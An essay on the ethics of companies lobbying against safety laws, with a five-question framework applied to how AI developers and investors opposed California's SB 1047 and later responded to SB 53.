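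Selfish motives matter more as a warning about a rule's details. Grey's clean company wants a tax higher than the damage justifies, and a large company may want paperwork that does little for safety. Legislators can test such a company by proposing a version that protects the public equally well without handicapping smaller competitors. If the company loses interest, it probably supported the original rule for the harm it would do to those competitors.

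### Evidence of good faith

Outsiders cannot see what a manager believes, but they can compare what the company tells legislators with what it says and does elsewhere. If its executives warn the public that the product could cause a disaster while its lobbyists tell a legislature that the danger is imaginary, the company is misleading at least one audience. Warnings in reports to investors are weaker evidence, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk to protect the company from lawsuits. A costly safety programme is stronger evidence of what the company believes.

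A company can also believe, without contradiction, that a danger is serious and that a particular bill would do nothing about it, but it should then be able to say which provision would fail and why. Consistency proves little, however, if the company has always denied the danger because admitting it would be expensive.

A company that accepts that the danger is real but opposes the bill should be able to offer a workable alternative. Suppose it opposes the $130 million safeguard and proposes a monitoring system that costs $50 million and prevents $80 million of the expected damage. This would leave society $30 million better off, instead of $30 million worse off under the original rule. The offer is more credible if the company provides specific wording while legislators still have time to use it, and most credible if the company keeps supporting the alternative after the original bill has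 failed. A company that promises to work with legislators on a better approach but loses interest once the bill fails probably just wanted to defeat it. If the company thinks there is no danger, it has no reason to propose an alternative, and its case depends on its evidence about the danger.

Published cost estimates are useful because other people can redo the calculation, so a bare claim that a rule would cost $130 million is nearly useless. The company should separate the cost of equipment from the cost of delay, give the full range its engineers consider plausible, and state how likely an accident would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. For the $130 million safeguard, that probability is about 1 in 770. Legislators who think an accident is more likely than that then know that they disagree with the company about the danger, not the cost. The company can show any figures that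 are trade secrets to the legislature's own analysts in confidence.

If the law passes, outsiders can compare the company's cost estimate with what it spends. A company that predicted $130 million and then spent $30 million may have found a cheaper method that nobody foresaw. But if its estimates turn out several times too high on one law after another, legislators should stop believing them.

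## Defences: the right to lobby, duties to shareholders and what rivals do

Suppose a company knows that a safety bill would reduce a serious danger at a reasonable cost, and campaigns against it anyway. The company can't say it misjudged the bill, but it could still claim that it has a right to lobby, that its managers have a duty to shareholders to run the campaign, or that its rivals' conduct leaves it no choice.

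### The case for letting companies lobby

Néron starts by presuming that corporate lobbying is legitimate, so critics must show what is wrong with a campaign before the company has to defend it.

The first of his three arguments is from free association. If one angler may write to his senator to oppose a dam, a thousand anglers may form a club and write together, and it is hard to see why they should lose that freedom by forming a company instead. The Supreme Court's majority in *Citizens United* reasoned similarly, and Padfield, in *The Silent Role of Corporate Theory in the Supreme Court's Campaign Finance Cases*, quotes its description of corporations as "associations of citizens". The four dissenting justices saw corporations as creations of the state that "differ from natural persons in fundamental ways".

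A company has a weaker claim to speak for its shareholders than an angling club has to speak for members who joined because they care about the river. Most shareholders buy shares for the return, often through a pension fund, and may not know which bills the company opposes. Even if every shareholder agreed with the campaign, their agreement would not be enough to defend it. If no shareholder may endanger strangers to save money, forming a company does not give them permission to do so.

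Néron distinguishes two versions of his second argument, Madison's case for competing interests. In the first, companies and other private groups check one another's power and the government's. In the second, the participation of many groups gives legislators more information and points of view. As a senator in 1956, John F. Kennedy defended lobbyists on the second ground, calling them "expert technicians" who could explain difficult subjects clearly. In a longer extract that Ostas quotes, Kennedy adds that members of Congress represent places, so lobbyists are useful because they speak for trades and industries spread across many districts.

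The two versions protect different conduct. The argument from information fully supports a company that gives legislators accurate data about its product and then accepts their decision. A company that threatens to fund a legislator's opponent supplies no information about the bill, so it can appeal only to the balance of power. That balance often fails over safety bills, because the people those bills would protect rarely organize.

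Many lobbyists defend their work by comparing it to that of a courtroom lawyer, who argues for one side and leaves justice to the judge. Ostas quotes Thomas Susman, a Washington lawyer who once chaired the American Bar Association's committee on lobbying. Susman argues that Congress, not the lobbyist, should decide whether cheap hydroelectric power for the poor matters more than unspoilt rivers. His argument has some merit, since lobbyists have no special insight into the public good and nobody elected them to pursue it.

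Ostas thinks comparing lobbying to advocacy in court may be a good defence as long as all sides have a voice. A court ensures that both parties can present their case, but a legislature may hear only from the industry. The defence is therefore stronger when a safety bill has well-funded supporters than when only its opponents are heard. Even then, the comparison is limited, since courts allow one-sided advocacy partly because the state is about to punish somebody or settle a dispute between people who each have a claim. A company that wants to go on endangering its neighbours does not face the loss of liberty that a defendant might.

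Néron's remaining argument extends the case for self-interest in markets to politics. Reginald Jones, a former head of General Electric, reportedly said that he could do more for the company by working on tax policy in Washington than by pricing refrigerators. He may have been right, but cutting refrigerator prices to win customers leaves those customers better off, while a tax break for the company may only leave other taxpayers with a larger bill.

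Justice John Paul Stevens argued in his dissent in *Citizens United* that corporations' legal structure and money make them especially well equipped to seek laws that favour their owners. He thought their rent seeking could therefore do more damage than anyone else's. Adam Smith did not extend his idea of the invisible hand to politics. Néron points out that much of *The Wealth of Nations* attacks merchants for using political influence to secure monopolies.

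The presumption still holds after these replies, but it can be rebutted. It gives a company good reason to expect a hearing and puts the burden of proof on the critics. Once they have shown that a particular campaign would keep a serious danger in place, the presumption is no longer a defence.

### Legal rights and their moral use

American law strongly protects lobbying, and Ostas traces the protection to three First Amendment rights: free speech, free association and the right to petition the government. If Congress restricted what lobbyists may say about a bill, it would almost certainly have to show that the restriction was the least intrusive way to achieve a compelling purpose, and few laws pass that test. The Supreme Court has upheld milder rules, such as a law that made lobbyists disclose their activities. It also upheld a law that denied tax-exempt status to organizations that lobby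 heavily, on the grounds that the government need not subsidize speech.

*Citizens United* concerns election spending, not lobbying. It permits unlimited spending only if the spender acts independently of candidates, and corporations still may not give money directly to federal candidates. According to the Center for Political Accountability's *Corporate Political Activity Primer* (2026), political spending by companies and their top executives is at an all-time high, and the law does not always require companies to disclose what they spend.

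Competition law also protects lobbying, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965. In the first, railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public against the trucking industry. The firm presented the railroads' material as the views of independent citizens and civic groups, and the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. The court ruled for the railroads because the Act does not forbid companies to seek government action together, even to hurt a competitor. The protection does not cover a "sham", such as a series of baseless legal objections that a company files only to obstruct a rival.

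The railroad case also shows that a legal right does not settle the moral question. The justices agreed that the firm's deception fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but they ruled for the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act was not a code of political ethics.

There are good reasons for the law to protect even bad lobbying. An official with the power to punish companies for harmful campaigns could use it on companies that criticize him, and judges would have to decide which bills were good for the public. These reasons do not apply to citizens, journalists or a company's own employees who judge a campaign, since none of them can fine the company or ban its advertisements. People often have a right to do something wrong, meaning that nobody may forcibly stop them. The First Amendment allows a newspaper to publish a true story that humiliates a private person for no good reason,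 but it does not make publishing the story right.

In *Lobbying Is an Honorable Profession*, the lobbying lawyer Nicholas Allard defends his trade by appeal to the right to petition. That right gives lobbying a dignity that its critics tend to forget, because a government that people could not petition would be far worse than one that hears too much from companies. But a company can have a duty not to ask for something it has a right to ask for.

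Other legal systems could also set different limits on lobbying. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2026) describes a proposal by its researcher Beneke Avila that EU competition authorities should deal with corporate political activity where there is a high risk of regulatory capture. If the EU adopted the proposal, a campaign that is lawful in Washington might be unlawful in Brussels. It would be odd if that legal difference alone determined whether the campaign was morally acceptable.

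### What citizens could reasonably reject

*Citizens as Contractualist Stakeholders*, by the philosopher David Silver (2012), offers a way to decide which uses of the right to lobby are acceptable. It relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory that an action is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. For Silver, a person can reasonably reject a principle if it would seriously damage her ability to run her own life and an alternative would not damage anybody else's as badly.

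Silver thinks citizens have a much stronger objection to the principle that companies may enter politics whenever it is profitable than investors have to rejecting it. Investors would lose some of their returns if society rejected the principle, but citizens could lose fair consideration of their interests and part of their say in how they are governed if society accepted it. People may invest in companies, because property helps them plan their lives, but they may not set up a company that pursues profit through politics without regard to the effect on other citizens. Such a company might even work against its own investors, who also have to live under the laws it obtains.

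Silver imagines health insurers working together to defeat a bill that would give every worker affordable medical cover. Workers without cover could object, even healthy ones, because worrying about illness takes up so much of their attention. He treats their objection as provisional, because the bill might harm other people even more.

Silver treats misleading the public as a separate wrong and compares it to fraud. Citizens who believe a company's false claims about climate change vote on the basis of false information, just as a swindler's victim signs a contract on that basis. A company can also wrong citizens without deceiving them, for example by hiring officials' friends and relatives as lobbyists to obtain weak safety rules for offshore drilling. Silver accepts that drilling involves a trade-off between affordable oil and the risk of spills, and that oil companies have information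 legislators need. He wants the companies' dealings with officials to be open enough for voters to hold the officials responsible.

Silver thinks managers may concentrate on profit if they have good reason to believe that something else protects citizens' interests. For example, a manager in a country that allows only tiny campaign contributions could decide on purely financial grounds whether to make one. He does not think American managers can assume that citizens have such protection after *Citizens United*.

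This is also his reply to Milton Friedman, who held that legislators set the rules and companies seek profit within them. That division of labour can work only if legislators set the rules. A company that uses its influence to shape those rules for its own benefit can no longer assume that its pursuit of profit serves everyone.

Contractualism differs from a cost-benefit test because it compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. If a company with a million equal shareholders has to buy a $30 million safeguard, each shareholder loses $30, which is trivial compared with one stranger's death. Even at $130 million, a price at which the safeguard in the earlier example cost more than it saved, each would lose only $130. But before an accident happens, each stranger faces only a small chance of death, and contractualists disagree about whether to weigh the chance or the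 death itself. Weighing the death itself could rule out aeroplanes, since they sometimes crash and kill people on the ground. Silver's approach is therefore better at explaining why the people in danger have a complaint than at determining how much safety a law should require.

### Duties to shareholders

A manager who declines to fight a costly rule is being generous with other people's money. In the earlier example, refusing to run the campaign costs the shareholders $4 million. Some of them may be retired teachers who depend on a pension fund. They cannot watch the manager closely, and they trusted him to look after their savings rather than spend them to satisfy his own moral views.

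Heath thinks managers should put shareholders ahead of other groups when their interests conflict, but should not exploit market failures even for the shareholders' benefit. He derives both duties from the manager's professional role, and von Kriegstein sees a weakness in this. A manager who has exploited a market failure could say that he faced two conflicting professional duties and chose loyalty to the shareholders. People who face such a conflict usually deserve some sympathy.

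Von Kriegstein removes the conflict by arguing that the duty falls first on shareholders and that managers only inherit it. The argument relies on what the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster called the *nemo dat* principle, from a Latin maxim that nobody can give what he does not have. If shareholders may not keep a market failure in place for profit, they have no right to have a manager do it for them, and a manager who refuses does not betray them. Von Kriegstein adds that a manager who does it anyway is disloyal, because he involves his employers in a wrong.

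The principle has exceptions. A person who may not handle a toxic chemical himself may hire an expert to do so, because the expert's training protects other people. This exception does not cover lobbyists, whose expertise makes a campaign against a safety law more likely to succeed, which leaves the people in danger worse off. Ostas applies the principle to hired lobbyists, one of whom described the job as "to advance the interests of my association or client. Period."

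Shareholders often know too little about the company to tell whether its lobbying is wrong. Von Kriegstein replies that they rely on managers to protect them from moral compromise as well as to run the business. Even if some shareholders do not care, a manager should not assume that most are like that. A manager who says that loyalty requires the campaign accuses shareholders of wanting profit even by immoral means, and few of them have given such an instruction. A manager who declines to lobby might lose his job, but von Kriegstein thinks boards are often more receptive to moral reasons for lower profits than managers fear. American courts also give managers wide discretion over business decisions, so he has little reason to fear a shareholder lawsuit.

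A harder objection is that shareholders may have more freedom in politics than von Kriegstein's argument allows. People often vote for their own financial interests. If a shareholder may vote against a candidate because his support for the safety bill would lower the value of her shares, perhaps she may also authorize a manager to oppose the bill. The *nemo dat* principle only passes on whatever duties shareholders have, so the reply has to rest on the duty itself. A woman who voted to leave her neighbours in serious danger to save $30 would be acting shabbily, even though one vote rarely matters. A company has much less excuse than she does, because it pools the money of a million such people and spends it where it is most likely to change the result.

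The shareholder defence is also self-defeating when a company uses it to justify weakening regulation. Strine and Walter (2015), in *Conservative Collision Course?*, point out a tension between *Citizens United* and the conservative theory of the corporation. The court assumed that shareholders can restrain a company's political spending, but under the conservative theory they can barely check whether managers are pursuing profit. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge (2015) summarizes another part of their argument in a response. According to his summary, conservatives defend the focus on shareholders partly by arguing that regulation controls external costs better than appeals to corporate conscience do. If companies then spend shareholders' money to undermine regulation, they weaken one of the main reasons for letting managers focus on shareholders.

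### Rivals who lobby

A company could accept all this and still say that behaving well alone is too risky. If its competitors lobby and it does not, they may win laws that favour them, take its customers and put it out of business. The public would not benefit, because the market would then be left to the companies with the fewest scruples.

Such a defence could be a justification or an excuse. A justified act is not wrong, all things considered, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital. An excused act is wrong, but the circumstances reduce the blame. A clerk who falsifies a safety record because her boss has threatened to fire her has an excuse, though perhaps not a complete one. The difference matters in practice because someone with an excuse should still wish she could have acted otherwise, and should try to change the circumstances that put her under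 pressure.

*Markets, Games, and Lobbying* builds on Heath's view of the market as a staged competition and argues that business is enough like a game to weaken some ordinary moral duties within it. But lobbying routinely produces market failures, and companies often lobby for that purpose, so the paper concludes that lobbying is impermissible within the competition, though conditionally excusable. This is too harsh on lobbying in general, since a company that presses for a good pollution law is correcting a market failure, but it is more plausible for lobbying meant to keep a market failure in place.

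Some lobbying against rivals is legitimate. Hasnas (2014) argues in *Lobbying and Self-Defense* that lobbying for a benefit at other people's expense is morally equivalent to attacking them, and that the people under attack may lobby to defend themselves. This argument could justify a small cigarette maker in fighting paperwork designed to ruin it. It doesn't justify a company whose product endangers its neighbours in fighting a well-designed safety rule, because the danger comes from the company and the neighbours who ask for the rule are defending themselves.

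Von Kriegstein sets demanding conditions for companies that do need an excuse. Everyone else doing something can never make it permissible, and can excuse a company only if competition seriously threatens its survival, which he doubts is true in most industries. The company must also try to change the situation, by agreeing on standards with its competitors or by alerting the government. At the very least, it must not lobby against effective regulation. Von Kriegstein takes these last conditions from the economist William Baumol, who called the attitude "meta-voluntarism".

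A rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive pressure that a company could cite as an excuse for neglecting safety. Suppose proper fire tests would cost each of ten battery companies $30 million. A company that tests voluntarily must raise its prices or accept lower profits, while the other nine can undercut it. If it skips the tests to survive, it has some excuse. A law requiring all ten to test would solve this problem, so a company that says it would gladly test if its rivals did too has good reason to welcome the law.

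Staying out of the campaign against the law does not put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals either. In the earlier example of ten lobbying companies, one company's absence would raise the law's chance of passing only from 40 to 40.5 percent. This costs the company an expected $150,000 (half a percent of $30 million), but each rival loses the same amount, and the company saves what it would have spent on lobbying. If the other nine defeat the law, it avoids the tests too. Its rivals might resent its absence, but they cannot use it to take its customers.

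The excuse is stronger when a rule burdens competitors unequally. A large fixed cost may ruin a small company, a rival may be lobbying for an exemption, or foreign competitors may be outside the law's reach, as American AI companies often say of Chinese developers. Even so, a company should first look for a remedy that fits the unfairness. It can oppose the rival's exemption, ask for a shared testing laboratory, or propose that imported batteries pass the same tests. Defeating the whole law would protect the company from unfair competition but leave everybody's neighbours in danger. That could be excusable if the company showed that the threat to it was grave and that no narrower remedy was available.

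### Five questions to ask about a campaign

These arguments leave five questions to ask when a company opposes a safety law:

1. Is there an uncorrected external risk? If outsiders face no serious danger, or if existing law already makes the company bear the cost, there is no market failure for the company to preserve. The presumption in favour of lobbying then stands, unless the company is doing something else wrong.
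2. Would the rule reduce the risk at acceptable cost? A real danger does not justify every law against it. Since the answer is often uncertain, critics should judge a company by the evidence available when it acted, and should be slower to condemn it where informed people without a stake in the result disagreed.
3. Did the company offer an equivalent? A company that supports a cheaper rule with the same protection objects only to the form of the bill. One that offers less may be objecting to the protection itself.
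4. Was it truthful? The right to lobby is easiest to defend when lobbying informs legislators, and deception is wrong even if the bill deserved to fail.
5. Did it affect the outcome? The answer helps to show how much harm the company did and what amends it owes, though a failed campaign can still be wrong.

The answers cannot be added up into a score. Honest lobbying can still be entrenchment if the danger is real, the rule is worth its cost and the company offers no comparable alternative. A company that tells the truth about a good bill, proposes a workable substitute and loses has done little that others could object to.

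There is no separate question about motive, because a selfish company can support a good law and a sincere one can defeat it. Duties to shareholders are left out because they cannot authorize a wrong. Pressure from rivals mainly affects how much blame a company deserves. But if a rule would drive careful companies out of business and leave the market to careless ones it does not cover, legislators should count that as a drawback of the rule.

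## Opposition to California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to reduce the chance that the most expensive AI models would cause a catastrophe. Several companies that train such models opposed the bill or asked legislators to narrow it, and two investment firms campaigned publicly against it. Both houses passed an amended version at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

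### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth as many operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill mostly applied to models that nobody had built yet. It also covered companies that further trained, or fine-tuned, such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

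The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harms where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

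Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, except for trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and the bill would have banned release if the model still posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

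The state attorney general would have enforced these duties. If a violation hurt somebody, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, and 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order to stop a violation.

SB 1047 would have barred an AI company from punishing employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) explains that existing law mainly protected people who reported violations of state law. The Assembly privacy committee recommended the wider protection in June 2024, shortly after current and former employees of AI companies warned in an open letter that these companies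 had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

### The August amendments

The version that companies fought in June and July was stricter than the August version. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, executives would have had to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the process. In August, legislators replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care", which the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as the most common standard in existing liability law. They also removed the perjury provision, dropped the proposed division, and limited the fines the state could seek when nobody had been harmed.

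Some changes made the bill stronger. Developers now had to publish their protocols instead of only sending them to the state, and audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version. The final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat, although the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that the attorney general could now seek only court orders, and only after a catastrophe.

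### What the developers asked for

On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the bill's focus on safety but that Congress and federal agencies should regulate the most capable models. It argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the protocols and the state board, it objected to California running them rather than to what developers would have to do.

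Google sent its objections to the legislature and Newsom's administration in June. The newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Alice Friend, who led Google's AI policy work, thought the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that an Assembly analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and Meta as having "concerns". In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained that no accepted benchmarks existed for the required safety tests and that the bill put "unrealistic obligations" on developers who publish their models.

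In a letter on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support SB 1047 as it stood but listed the changes that would win its support. It wanted the state to require every covered developer to publish a safety protocol and describe it honestly, but to let the developer decide what the protocol contained. A developer whose weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best. Its executives had spent months drafting a similar policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

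Some of Anthropic's other requests had less to do with scientific uncertainty. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and narrower whistleblower protections. Legislators accepted many of its amendments but not these two. In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and that the burden on companies like itself looked manageable.

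Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, posted in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

Companies also acted through trade associations. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to groups that did. Members do not always agree with their association, and Anthropic at least told legislators in its own letters where it disagreed.

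### Investors, start-ups and researchers

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website where Californians could send their representatives a ready-made letter against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, organized a letter that about 140 start-ups signed. Both presented themselves as defenders of small companies against large ones, but Transformer notes that both owned stakes in OpenAI. Investors in a company that trains dangerous models profit from the risk. On von Kriegstein's view, the duties fall on shareholders first, so these investors cannot leave them to the company's managers.

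Most of the start-ups, by contrast, build products on models that other companies train, and they worried mainly about losing access to those models. They had a financial interest in the bill, but they would not have created most of the risk it addressed.

Researchers disagreed about the bill. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it, and other academics defended it in an *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. But *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a column published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that developers could not know which safeguards would count as "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed about this. Mozilla (2024), with the research group EleutherAI and the company Hugging Face, raised concerns about the bill's effect on openly published models. This disagreement is evidence that opponents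 could have had honest reasons to oppose the bill, though it does not show that any particular company did.

### Disputed claims about the bill

Y Combinator's letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill's June version did include a penalty for perjury, but Wiener (2024) pointed out in an open letter to both investment firms that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury.

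a16z was more careful at first. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could lead to jail, which was true of deliberate lies. In its reply to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) called his account of perjury generally correct, but objected that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about how much harm a model might do. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the reports less useful. That was a reasonable criticism, and legislators removed the perjury provision about two weeks later.

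Wiener exaggerated when he wrote that the bill did not apply to start-ups. Its threshold was based on spending on a model rather than company size, so a start-up that spent more than $100 million on computing power could have been covered. But a16z made bigger mistakes, overstating the bill's reach. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, although fine-tuning a model made a company a developer only if the fine-tuning exceeded a high threshold. It also warned that at least three models already exceeded this threshold, but it counted the computing power used to train them from scratch.

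The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill would apply to companies outside California. Y Combinator claimed it would not, while Wiener said it would cover any developer doing business in the state. a16z replied that the bill contained no such condition, and the definition of a developer did not in fact mention California. Courts would probably have had to decide whether out-of-state companies were covered.

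Wiener's letter accusing the investors of inaccuracy was wrong about liability. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June version of the bill also allowed legal action over an imminent threat to public safety, and Anthropic understood that the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

Other claims were true but showed less than opponents suggested. In a letter asking for a veto, the trade association NetChoice (2024) and its allies wrote that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. The absence of past cases is weak evidence about a rare risk, especially if future models will be more capable. They also cited research that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own, but this does little to show whether a terrorist could use one to design a weapon.

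### The best arguments against the bill

Newsom later objected mainly to the bill's use of computing power to decide which models it covered. Computing power is a crude measure of danger. The Assembly committee accepted that models above the threshold might be harmless and that models a tenth as large might one day be dangerous. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold number of operations, but not the minimum training cost of $100 million. If the price of computing power halved, a model that had cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous. The threshold was still useful because it let companies tell in advance whether the law applied to them and spared most small ones. Its crudeness made the bill less complete, but a rule that reduces only some of a risk can still be worth having.

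The objection about open-weight models was more serious. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and change the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Y Combinator warned that the bill's shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on such models, but the final text required developers to shut down only models they controlled.

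The harder problem was responsibility for changes other people made to a model. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it using almost a third as much computing power as the original training. The committee also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Leaked figures cited by the committee suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

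A developer might therefore have decided it was safer not to publish a powerful model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that this would have especially hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own. Open models also bring benefits that their developers do not capture, for example when an academic uses one for medical research. A rule that discourages publication may remove this external benefit along with the external risk.

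If somebody could cheaply turn a published model into a tool for building a biological weapon, there would have been good reason to discourage its release. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Its final wording was confusing, though. One part of a definition covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap changes that people on both sides worried about most.

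Opponents also thought it unfair to hold developers liable for what criminals do with their models. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wanted the law to focus on "the actual bad actors". Anthropic's July letter gives a good answer. A developer can train an AI system to refuse to help with an attack, and can test whether the training worked. A court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. Punishing the attacker afterwards may do little to prevent a catastrophe, particularly if he does not expect to survive it. a16z argued that federal law already bans weapons of mass destruction, but those laws give developers little reason to make their models safer.

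There were good reasons to prefer federal action. Weapons and cyberattacks cross state lines, federal agencies hold most of the classified information about them, and complying with fifty different state laws would be expensive. But SB 1047 would not have blocked a federal law. It directed developers to consider guidance from federal institutes, and it did not apply where federal law preempted it. Anthropic agreed that Congress might be the best place for such rules in theory, but feared that it would not act in time.

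### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought the state had no role. He also thought a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing, and so rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter.

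Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, without considering whether they were used in dangerous settings. His first objection is a reason to cover more companies, which the industry would probably have liked even less.

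Companies and their allies tried to influence Governor Newsom's decision, but it is hard to tell how much effect they had. Google had written to his administration, OpenAI had sent him a copy of its letter, and NetChoice and its allies had asked him to veto the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress, whom CCIA names, had also asked for a veto. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had already explained her objections in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), and OpenAI cited her in its own letter.

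Newsom's veto message is limited evidence of why he vetoed the bill, because a governor need not publish all his reasons. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Google had made a similar argument, but a governor whose state depends on the industry could easily have reached it on his own.

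### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend how to regulate the most capable models. Wiener used their report to write a new bill, SB 53. The state senate approved an early version 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom signed the final version in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

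Like SB 1047, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and let employees raise concerns without fear of punishment. It omits SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its annual audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with at least $10 million under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a newly trained model. Senator Scott Wiener's office says the law makes existing voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding.

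Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. But a year earlier, Anthropic had told Newsom that disclosure alone might let companies adopt very weak safety practices with no consequence beyond public disapproval. It had also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, but SB 53 added few such incentives.

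In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This proposal was more specific than its 2024 letter because it named other rules that could serve the same purpose. Meta called SB 53, the law Newsom signed, a positive step. The industry's acceptance of SB 53 suggests that it did not oppose every state rule, but SB 53 also required much less of it than SB 1047 would have.

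### The five questions, company by company

The first two questions are about the bill, so the answers are the same for every company. At least the more powerful models that the bill anticipated probably posed an uncorrected external risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ordinary liability law already gave developers some reason to be careful, but no company could pay for the worst disasters. Anthropic acknowledged that private incentives were inadequate.

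It is less certain whether the bill would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. If compliance had cost a developer $5 million a year, the bill would have needed to lower the annual probability of a catastrophe causing $500 million of damage by at least one percentage point to be worth the money. For a $50 billion catastrophe, a hundredth of a percentage point would have been enough. These figures leave out the benefits lost if developers stopped publishing their models, which could have been the largest cost.

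Anthropic's judgment that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs is some evidence in its favor, because Anthropic would have had to comply. But Anthropic already had a safety policy much like the one the bill required, so complying might have cost it less than it would have cost some competitors. The final bill was probably worth passing, though an informed person could reasonably have disagreed.

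The companies' answers to the other three questions differ:

| | Did it offer an equivalent? | Was it truthful? | Did it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No; it supported federal bills that did much less | Mostly, though it gave little evidence that engineers would leave | Unclear |
| Google | It was open to amendments | No clear falsehood in its reported objections | Unclear |
| Meta | No specific alternative in its reported objections | It made the lack of benchmarks sound more decisive than it was | Unclear |
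| Anthropic | Partly | Yes | Yes; legislators adopted many of its amendments |
| a16z | No | Partly; it misdescribed who would be covered | It may have helped to remove the perjury provision |
| Y Combinator | No | No; its claim about jail was false | It may have helped to remove the perjury provision |

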